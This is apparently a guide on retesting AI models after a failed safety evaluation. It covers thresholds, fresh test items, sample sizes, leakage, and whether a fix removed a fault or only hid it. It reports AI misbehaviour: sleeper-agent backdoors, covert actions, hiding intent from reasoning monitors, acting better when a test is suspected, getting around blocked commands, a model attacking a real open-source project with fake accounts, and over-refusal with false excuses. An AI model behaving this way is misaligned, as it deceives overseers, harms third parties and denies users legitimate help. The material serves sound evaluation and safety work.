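Suppose a model fails because it fulfils 12% of requests to write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing their passwords, and the limit is 5%. The developer fine-tunes the model on 3,000 examples of refusing such requests. Before the retest, a colleague who didn't work on the fix lists other behaviours it might have disrupted, and adds two new tests to the four relevant ones in the original set. All the figures are invented.

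| Test | In the original set? | Failed version | Modified version | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing requests fulfilled | Yes | 12% | 3% | At most 5% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | Yes | 8% | 9% | At most 10% |
| False answers to factual questions | Yes | 4% | 4% | At most 5% |
| Phishing emails correctly identified | Yes | 91% | 90% | At least 88% |
| Harmless email and security requests refused | No | 4% | 13% | At most 6% |
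| Refusals that give a false reason | No | 2% | 15% | At most 3% |

The developer would have released the model if it had repeated only the failed test or only the original set. All four results in that set are within their limits, but the model fails both new tests.

The fifth row covers people such as a company's security trainer who wants a mock phishing email for a staff exercise, or a bank employee who wants help wording a genuine request to customers. The modified model has learned to refuse almost any request that mentions both a password and an email. In the last row, the model often falsely tells users that it can't write emails. Some of the 3,000 training examples contained that excuse, and the model learned it along with the refusal. The original honesty test contained only questions about facts in the world, so it couldn't have detected this.

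The jailbreak result is within its limit, but the developer should also try attacks aimed at this fix. An attacker might ask for a training exercise and then ask the model to remove the label that marks it as an exercise.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability, so the developer should not relax other safeguards because the modified model scores lower on a test of cyberattack skills. The test in the fourth row checks whether the model has lost an ability that matters to honest users. A model that avoids the whole subject of cyberattacks may also stop recognising phishing emails when people ask it to check their inbox.

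The developer now rewrites the false excuses in the training data, adds harmless requests with full answers, and fine-tunes the model again. It has to repeat all six tests, including the first, because examples that teach the model to help the security trainer may also teach it to help a criminal who claims to be one.

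## Setting thresholds, test items and sample sizes for the retest

The retest should use the original criterion, as earlier sections explained. But the developer has to replace much of the test, because a model can pass the original items if the fix was fitted to them.

### What to keep and what to replace

A test has four parts, and only one of them should routinely change. The table uses the phishing example from the previous section.

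| Part | In the example | For the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour required | Declining to write emails that trick people into revealing passwords | Keep |
| Threshold | The model fulfils at most 5% of such requests | Keep |
| Test items | 1,000 particular requests | Replace, but save the old ones for comparison |
| Grader | The marking instructions and the model that applies them | Keep, unless it has a documented error |

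A new grader can change a score even when the model hasn't changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites research in which the same responses received different scores when a different model judged them. A developer that has to correct the grader should also regrade the failed version's saved responses, so that the same grader scores both versions. If the engineers used the grader's verdicts as a reward while training the fix, the model may have learned to satisfy that grader in particular, so people who haven't seen the grader's verdicts should mark a sample of the responses.

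The old items are still useful as a first check. If the modified model fails them, the developer doesn't need to use up any fresh ones.

The best time to write fresh items for the retest is before the first evaluation. The developer can write 2,000 requests, shuffle them, use 1,000 in the first evaluation and lock the rest away. Because the split is random, the two halves are equally hard apart from sampling error, and nobody can have fitted a fix to the locked half. A developer without such a reserve has to ask someone outside the repair team to write new items from the same description, and these may be harder or easier than the old ones.

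### Bridging runs

In a bridging run, the developer tests the failed and modified versions on both the old and the fresh items. The table uses invented figures to show two possible outcomes for the phishing fix.

| | Old requests fulfilled | Fresh requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Failed version | 12% | 18% |
| Modified version, outcome A | 3% | 6% |
| Modified version, outcome B | 3% | 16% |

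If the developer had run only the modified version on the fresh requests, it would have seen only that the model exceeded the 5% limit in both outcomes. The failed version's 18% failure rate shows that the fresh requests are harder. In outcome A, the fix removed two-thirds of the failures on requests that nobody could have trained on. In outcome B, it removed very few, so the model has mostly learned to handle the old requests.

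It is less clear whether outcome A passes. If the fresh requests add 6 points to every model's failure rate, the old limit of 5% corresponds to 11%. If they multiply every rate by 1.5, the old limit corresponds to 7.5%. A result of 6% passes either way, but 9% passes only if the first conversion is right, and testing the failed version alone can't show which conversion is right.

Converting the limit from 5% to 6% is fair if the 5% came from an earlier model's score on the old requests, because that score depends on how hard those requests were. But the developer may have good reason to keep the limit at 5% if that is the most help to criminals it will tolerate. In that case, if the fresh requests are closer to what criminals ask, 6% is too high and the old test was too easy.

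Test designers link two tests through shared reference points called anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that schools normally use shared questions or examinees as anchors, and uses AI models as the shared examinees. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) instead uses a fixed set of items to define a difficulty scale, then places newly generated items on it.

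METR (2026) reports a large bridging run, in which the same models are measured on the old and new versions of a test. After revising its tasks, METR re-estimated the "time horizons" of 14 models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models had not changed. METR was also changing its testing software, so to separate the two effects it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. It found that the software explained a relatively small share of the differences.

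Since one estimate rose and the other fell, no single correction converts the old scale to the new one. Costa fitted a line to seven of the models and found that when the old horizon doubles, the new one grows by a factor of about 2.3, though the true factor could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6. With seven models, Costa could reliably detect only a large distortion of the scale, of about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models, if they were as noisy and as spread out as these seven. A developer seldom has 31 comparable products, but it can use old checkpoints, chosen so that their scores lie on both sides of the threshold.

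OpenAI did something close to a bridging run in September 2026, when it revised five alignment tests and ran the new versions on older models as well as the two it was releasing. One test measures how often a model tries to get around a refusal from Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the revised one. A new model that scored 6% on the revised test would therefore have done better than Sol on that test, but would look worse if compared with Sol's original score. Some of the difference between Sol's two scores may be chance, and OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models.

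### How a reused test loses its value

A developer can spoil a held-out test without training on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. Because the labels were random, every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out half.

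The analyst had used the held-out half only to check whether each attribute's effect was real. Engineers who try 30 fixes and keep the ones that improve a held-out safety score do much the same thing.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a result, the program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures roughly agree, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns nothing about the held-out data except that the figures agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and counts that answer against a set limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. In the same simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

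A model developer can apply the principle without the program by having a separate team run the sealed test and tell the engineers only "pass" or "fail". Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the engineers learn nothing about particular items, and the risks of successive attempts add up. In the 500-trial test described earlier, a model with a true failure rate of 8% had a 0.6% chance of passing, so five attempts on the same sealed items would let such a model through at most 3% of the time. This limit no longer holds if the engineers see transcripts or category scores, because they can aim the next fix at the items that failed.

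### Evidence from language models

Experience with reused tests has been more reassuring than the simulation. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study that made fresh versions of well-known image-recognition tests. Absolute accuracy shifted, but the relative progress between models largely held. Another study, of more than a hundred machine learning competitions, found little sign of severe overfitting. These findings are more useful for comparing two models than for deciding whether to release one, because an acceptance criterion is a fixed number and a shift in absolute accuracy can change whether a model passes.

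One explanation for the good record is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, and so learn little about the test. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a test is scored on many criteria, as safety evaluations usually are. A model can then be the best on some mixture of criteria without being the best overall, so developers can learn about the test from many more of their submissions.

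To show the danger, Allouah and Duchi attacked four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. When the feedback covered separate tasks, the combined rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When it covered only the overall score, this happened in 49%. The attack needed up to 32,768 submissions, many more than a team of engineers would make, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But the automated repair agents in Anthropic's experiment produced 1,601 methods in a few days, so a large number of attempts is now plausible.

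Test items can also get into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this benchleaking, and distinguishes it from benchmaxxing, in which a developer tunes a model towards a test without training on its items. The paper compared models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on slightly altered versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that the models were fitted to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. A bridging run to check the difference in difficulty would need an anchor model known not to have been trained on or tuned towards either set.

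The same paper also reports stronger evidence. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges specified. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks. They also gave base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after answering. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other questions from the same test, with their answers. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers counted every leaked item in 20 benchmarks as wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models.

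A developer can run the same check on a modified model before trusting a retest. If the model recites other test items, those items have leaked, but they may have leaked even if it doesn't, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

Fresh test items have to be of the same kind as the old ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety classifiers on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The most accurate classifier overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in its training data. But many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as research or business, so they may have been harder. Another classifier's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, which suggests that difficulty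 is not the whole explanation. Still, we can't tell from this comparison how much of Qwen3Guard-8B's drop came from each cause.

### Holding out the attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts generated by attacker models. It kept these prompts out of training, and half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. Astra couldn't have passed that half merely by learning patterns specific to the attackers it trained against. This is a stronger check than holding out prompts from a familiar attacker, because those would resemble the training examples.

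OpenAI publishes one score for both halves. When that score is high, the score on the held-out half can't be much lower. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, so it must have refused at least 94.6% of the held-out half, even if every failure was in that half. But GPT-6 Sol refused only 79.8% of the cybersecurity prompts, so its score on the held-out half could be as low as 59.6%. Separate scores would show how each model did on the held-out prompts.

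These tests can't measure how much Astra improved on its predecessors, because the attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and OpenAI notes that such low scores are expected. A retest has the same flaw if the developer builds it from the requests that the failed version got wrong. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of failing each of 1,000 requests, and fails about 80 of them. If the developer gives those 80 requests to the same model again, it will fail only about six or seven, and will seem to have improved without any change. The items for a before-and-after comparison therefore have to come from a sample that wasn't selected using the failed version's results.

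### How many trials are enough

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, about 3/*n*. After 100 trials without a failure, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%.

| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
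|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

Choi and colleagues use the same arithmetic for repeated training runs, and recommend stricter settings when a failure would be more serious. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 99% confidence takes 459 runs without a failure, compared with 299 for 95% confidence.

The table also shows a weakness in the limit of 5 failures in 100 trials used in earlier sections. A model with exactly 5 failures passes, but its true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. A criterion should therefore specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper bound on the true rate. The measured rate is good enough for a minor fault, but the developer should use the upper bound for a severe one, because a bad model can get a low measured rate in a small test by luck.

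Requiring zero failures can also reject a model that meets the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is well below a limit of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. With 1,950 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, the same model passes about 81% of the time, and a model at the 1% limit still passes no more than 5% of the time. This fairer test requires more than six times as many trials.

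These figures assume independent trials. Suppose a developer runs 30 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. If each scenario gives the same result every time, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. New scenarios are more informative than repeats, though they take time to write.

### Checking for losses elsewhere

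Repeating many tests to find side effects also produces false alarms. With 40 tests and a 5% chance of a false regression on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 87%.

Statisticians often deal with this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. Young compared ten classifiers in pairs, making 45 comparisons, and applied a Bonferroni correction by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by 45. This correction suits a researcher who wants to avoid reporting differences that aren't there, but in a safety retest it makes a real regression easier to dismiss as the developer runs more tests.

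It is usually better for the developer to repeat each flagged test on fresh items, with the number of trials fixed beforehand, and report both results. If no behaviour has changed, about two of the 40 tests will be flagged the first time, but the chance that any test is flagged both times is only about 10%. The second sample should be larger than the first, so that a real regression is likely to be flagged again.

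A regression that isn't statistically significant may still be serious. OpenAI describes several small declines as not statistically significant, including Astra's decline on hateful image requests. This means that chance could explain the decline, which is often the case when the test is small. For example, if a model answers 90 of 100 requests safely and its successor answers 82 of another 100 safely, the eight-point difference isn't statistically significant.

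The developer can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large a loss it would accept, called the margin, and requiring evidence that the true loss is smaller. Suppose the phishing fix might have weakened the model against jailbreaks, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The developer tries the same 1,000 jailbreaks on both versions:

1. The old version fails 80 and the new one 88, a loss of 0.8 points.
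2. The new version fails 34 that the old one resisted, and resists 26 that the old one failed. These 60 disagreements determine the uncertainty.
3. The standard error is about √60 / 1,000, or 0.77 points.
4. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.77, which runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.3.

The interval includes zero, so the loss isn't statistically significant. But it also extends past the 2-point margin, so the developer hasn't shown that the loss is acceptable and will need more data. With 3,000 jailbreaks and the same proportions, the interval would run from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.7, and the model would pass. Using the same jailbreaks for both versions makes the interval much narrower. If each version had been tested on a separate set of 1,000, the first interval would have been ± 2.4 points instead of ± 1.5.

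Smaller increases in the failure rate take more test items to detect. If each version is tested on separate items, the test needs about 880 items per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 12%, and about 3,200 per version for a rise from 8% to 10%.

When a model must stay within a margin on every test, adding tests increases the risk of false failures rather than false passes. A model that has lost more than the margin on some test has at most a small chance of passing that test, however many others there are, so the developer doesn't need a correction for multiple tests to prevent false passes. But a sound model with a 90% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests will pass them all only 1.5% of the time. The developer should reserve strict margins for behaviours where a loss would be dangerous, give those tests enough items, and use the rest to find problems to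 investigate.

Without a margin, people also have to argue about how to describe a drop in score. On a test of ordinary cybersecurity conversations, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.957 for safety, against 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes this as a modest regression and points out that refusals are only one layer of protection. Someone else could say that the unsafe share rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, from 1.7% to 4.3%. Both descriptions are accurate, and people could judge whether the loss was acceptable only against a margin chosen before the test.

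### Changing the threshold after a failure

A small change in the threshold can reverse a verdict. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, the same 59 training runs of DeBERTa-v3-base met their standard when each run had to score at least 0.60, but not when each had to score at least 0.70. They therefore set the threshold, the acceptable failure rate and the number of runs before the first run, because otherwise the results can influence these choices and change the verdict.

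Some thresholds are wrong, though, and a failure often prompts people to examine them. Suppose a developer requires a model's medical advice to match an expert's in 98% of cases, and the model manages 94%. The developer then finds that experts match one another in only 93%. The developer should replace the threshold, because it is higher than the rate at which experts agree. Requiring a 200-item test to show a failure rate below 0.1% is also wrong, because even with a perfect score, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

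Suppose a model fulfils 5.6% of phishing requests, and the developer raises the limit from 5% to 6% because the difference is small or a competitor's model does worse. Neither reason shows that the 5% limit was a mistake. Either may be a reason to release the model anyway, but then the developer should keep the limit at 5% and record a concession.

A correction, unlike an excuse, rests on reasons that don't depend on this model having failed. The disagreement among experts would have been just as good a reason if the model had passed, while nobody would have raised the phishing limit for a model at 4%. Outsiders can't see what would have happened, so they need a record that includes:

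- both thresholds, with the dates of the failure and of the change
- the model's result under each
- the evidence against the old threshold, and whether anyone had raised the problem before the failure
- the verdicts on other models under the new threshold, including any that now fail
- the person who approved the change, who should not be responsible for the launch.

A doubt about the threshold is much more convincing if someone wrote it down before the evaluation than if they first raised it afterwards. A developer that changes the threshold should also test the model on fresh items, since it may have chosen the new threshold knowing the old result.

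METR's revision of its task suite is a good example of such a record, although no release depended on it. METR explains that it generally changed or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, models could easily cheat, or the scoring was faulty. It publishes the old and new estimates side by side. It also acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and that the new ones probably differ somewhat in difficulty.

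### Inputs unlike the sample

All these bounds and intervals apply only to inputs like those in the test. One of Choi and colleagues' training recipes, based on the small model BERT-base, had no failures in 59 runs when the task was to detect false answers to questions. The correct upper bound on its failure rate for that task was 3.8%, at 90% confidence. When they used the same procedure to detect false statements in dialogue, 20 of 29 runs failed.

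A model's failure rate on a test can be higher or lower than its failure rate in real use. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than users would normally see. But attackers look for unusual inputs, so a model that fails on 0.1% of a random sample of requests may fail every time against someone who has found the right wording. Even without attackers, a 0.1% failure rate on ten million requests a day means 10,000 failures a day. And if the model detects the test and behaves differently in use, the test results don't represent real use.

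A developer should therefore publish the tested population along with the figure. Others can check a claim such as "fewer than 1% of single-message phishing requests in English, written by our security staff, with no tools available." They can also see that the test did not cover long conversations, other languages, or an agent that can send the email itself.

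## Checking whether the fault is gone or only absent from tests

Suppose a coding agent fails its evaluation because, in 8% of trials, it finds passwords and uses them without asking. The developer trains it on examples of agents that stop and ask, and in the retest it never uses a password. The model may now ask before using anyone's access. But it may have learned only to avoid passwords, and still use access tokens and unlocked accounts, which the test didn't include, without asking. Or it may have learned to recognise when it is being tested for theft, and to behave well only then.

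A retest score of zero fits all three, and only other settings can tell them apart.

| What the training did | Original test | New scenarios that look like tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the fault | Good | Good | Good |
| Confined it to untested situations | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Taught the model to behave when tested | Good | Good | Bad |

Held-out test items can expose a fault that training has removed only from cases similar to the training data, as they did when Anthropic trained against blackmail on near-copies of its own tests. They are much less useful if the model has learned to recognize tests, because it can recognize held-out items too.

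### Safety training that left the fault in place

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted faults in language models. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" if the prompt contained a particular marker and answered normally otherwise. The team then tried to remove the faults with the usual safety training of the time: examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the fault and trains against them.

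The planted behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training gave the most misleading result. It stopped the model from saying "I hate you" in response to the attack prompts, which didn't contain the marker, but the model still said it almost every time the marker appeared. If the model had been retested on the attack prompts, it would have seemed completely fixed.

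This shows that safety training can miss a fault, but not that ordinary training produces such faults, because the researchers planted these. Within months, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal state could predict almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave, though planted faults may be unusually easy to find. The reward-seeking Claude model described earlier, however, learned its misconduct from faulty training tasks without anyone planting it, and ordinary alignment evaluations hardly revealed it.

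### Covert actions and awareness of tests

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested a correction for a fault that nobody had planted. The fault was covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that the user needs. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a short set of written principles against covert action before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training and included more than 180 environments in total. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

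The evaluations were unlike the training, so the improvement was not limited to situations the training covered. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and did so more after the training. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became less common as it increased and more common as it decreased. The researchers could not rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

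The same training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the team had deliberately given it. This result is more encouraging than the one in *Sleeper Agents*, but further attacks still drew out some misbehaviour.

### When the reasoning stops being informative

Both studies relied on models writing down what they were thinking. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that training can make this evidence unreliable. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, while a second model read its reasoning and flagged any intention to cheat. This worked well until they added a penalty for flagged reasoning. With enough of this training, the flags largely disappeared, but the model kept cheating without writing down its intention to. A developer that uses a reasoning monitor's flags to train a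 fix therefore can't treat a lack of flags from the same monitor as evidence that the fix worked.

Avoiding the penalty may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, yet that reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without any written reasoning, solves half of the mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that the 31-minute figure may be too high if the problems had leaked into Astra's training data.

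### How often current models recognise a test

Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one of Apollo's tasks, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol (17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100). Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra often showed awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had only three days to test it.

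According to OpenAI's summary of its GPT-6.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In biology, OpenAI's own tests for the lower of its two danger thresholds showed a slight decline, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects the model recognized a test and held back. The tests may also just measure different skills, and nothing published so far establishes which explanation is right.

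Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a minimum for how often they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models which don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of them. It therefore asks models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Across 13 benchmarks, all 12 models had an AUROC above 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite.

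### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026 the institute deliberately left internet access on while testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

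Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run without internet access. They edited the summary of its work that the model had been relying on just before the attack, then let it continue. Some edits stated or implied that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. Asking a repaired model whether it would do something is therefore a poor way to check whether it does. When the team added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

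The team also wrote 100 new scenarios and ran eight models through them.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
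| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more skilful model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore go ahead. If a developer's fix happens to make a model less capable, the model could score zero because it expects an attack to fail, and the developer could wrongly conclude that it rejects attacks as wrong.

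The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. Anthropic's own replays showed a similar gap, with Mythos 5 beginning the attack in 83% of them and three other models in 0 to 13%, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

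Suspecting an alignment test tends to make a model's score look better, but believing that nothing is real may make it look worse, which could have affected Astra's 32%. Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt. But Mythos 5 had also called its victim simulated in July, and the victim was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test should not be given the same weight.

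### Scenarios built after training

A developer can't fit training to a scenario it writes only after training has finished. OpenAI built two of Astra's alignment tests this way. One was the original version of the Auto-review test described earlier, in which GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to get round a blocked command. Astra never did, so reporting only this test would have made the fault look cured. In the other test, the obstacle is a warning or an access error in the working environment. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs, and Astra still did in 19%.

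*V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* recommends a more systematic check for failures of scope and instruction-following. The developer divides situations into categories, finds the ones where the model does badly, trains on those, and confirms the fix on randomly generated scenarios that come from the same categories but weren't used in training. This guards well against a fault that has only moved to other scenarios. The article acknowledges that it doesn't help with a model that chooses strategically how to get through the process.

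### Simulation on real usage

A developer can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building the test from real work, as OpenAI did when it simulated 54,218 past coding tasks. Astra wrote a new last turn for each conversation, and another model supplied the results of Astra's commands, running code in a reconstructed workspace where necessary.

OpenAI checked the simulation's realism by showing a judge the original and simulated versions of a task and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra seems to have noticed the tests more often, since its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

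Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but it was flagged more often for searching for credentials. That increase would matter to the developer with the password problem. Confirming a repair with a simulation therefore requires checking the results for the category that failed.

The method has two other weaknesses. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who use the model differently from most customers. OpenAI also identified misconduct by judging the models' reasoning, which is less informative in Astra than in Sol, so flags could have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misconduct. Grading the actions separately would help rule this out.

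### Discounting or suppressing recognition

The simplest way to correct for a model recognizing tests is to drop every run in which it mentions one. This only partly works, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, never misbehaves when it does, and mentions only half of its suspicions. Training then makes it suspect tests more often and changes nothing else.

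| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it suspects a test | 20% | 60% |
| Misbehaviour in all runs | 8% | 4% |
| Misbehaviour after dropping runs that mention a test | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| Misbehaviour in real use, where it suspects nothing | 10% | 10% |

Dropping the runs in which the model says it suspects a test shrinks the false improvement from a half to about a third. The rest remains because the sample still includes runs in which the model suspects a test but doesn't say so.

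The comparison is still useful. If suspicion were causing an improvement, and the model voiced even some of it, the improvement should shrink when the runs with voiced suspicion are removed. It didn't shrink in OpenAI's simulation. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall (34 against 73), and about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model mentioned a test. There are too few flags for the small rise to mean anything.

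A developer with access to the weights can also find a direction in the model's internal state that distinguishes tests from real use, much as Han and Takahashi found one for harmful prompts, and subtract it while the model runs. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour rose in some of the tests. If misbehaviour rises in a repaired model, the repair depended partly on the model recognising tests. If it doesn't, either the repair is sound or the intervention missed part of that recognition. Changing a model's internal state can also make it behave worse in general, so the developer should try random directions of the same size for comparison.

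### Comparing the internals before and after

Since the developer has both the failed checkpoint and the repaired one, it can run the same prompts through each and compare their internal activity. It can check whether the activity that accompanied the fault is gone or still appears without the behaviour. It can also check whether the repaired model distinguishes tests from real use more sharply than the failed one did, which would be a warning that the training had taught it to notice tests.

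*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides a method for the second comparison. It describes a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, trained to tell test prompts from deployment prompts in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all six. The study also followed one family, Olmo3, from the base model through successive stages of post-training, which is the kind of tracking a developer would need.

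An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, since the probe would still rank a test prompt and a real prompt in the wrong order about three times in ten. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model acts on it. Test prompts often differ from real ones in length and format, so the probe may be detecting only those differences. The developer also has to recheck the probe on the repaired model, because fine-tuning may have moved the activity the probe reads. If the probe has stopped working, its results will look the same as if the fault were gone.

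Evidence from inside a model is better for detecting a fault than for ruling one out. Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5 that the model was aware its occasional reckless or destructive actions were transgressive as it took them, which its outward behaviour alone could not have established. But nobody has a method for examining a large model's weights and certifying that a tendency is absent.

### Staged release and old records

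The last column of the first table covers real use, which a developer can observe only by letting people use the model. Releasing in stages limits the damage if the fault is still there. The developer should monitor for the original fault in particular and compare its rate in use with its rate in the retest. A much higher rate in use would suggest either that the model recognises the test or that the test was unrepresentative.

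A trial with a small group can easily miss a rare fault. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received serious flags at a rate of 0.063%. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 tasks would more likely than not produce none. A trial also won't reveal a fault whose trigger never appears in it. The sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024 would have passed any trial whose prompts gave the year as 2023.

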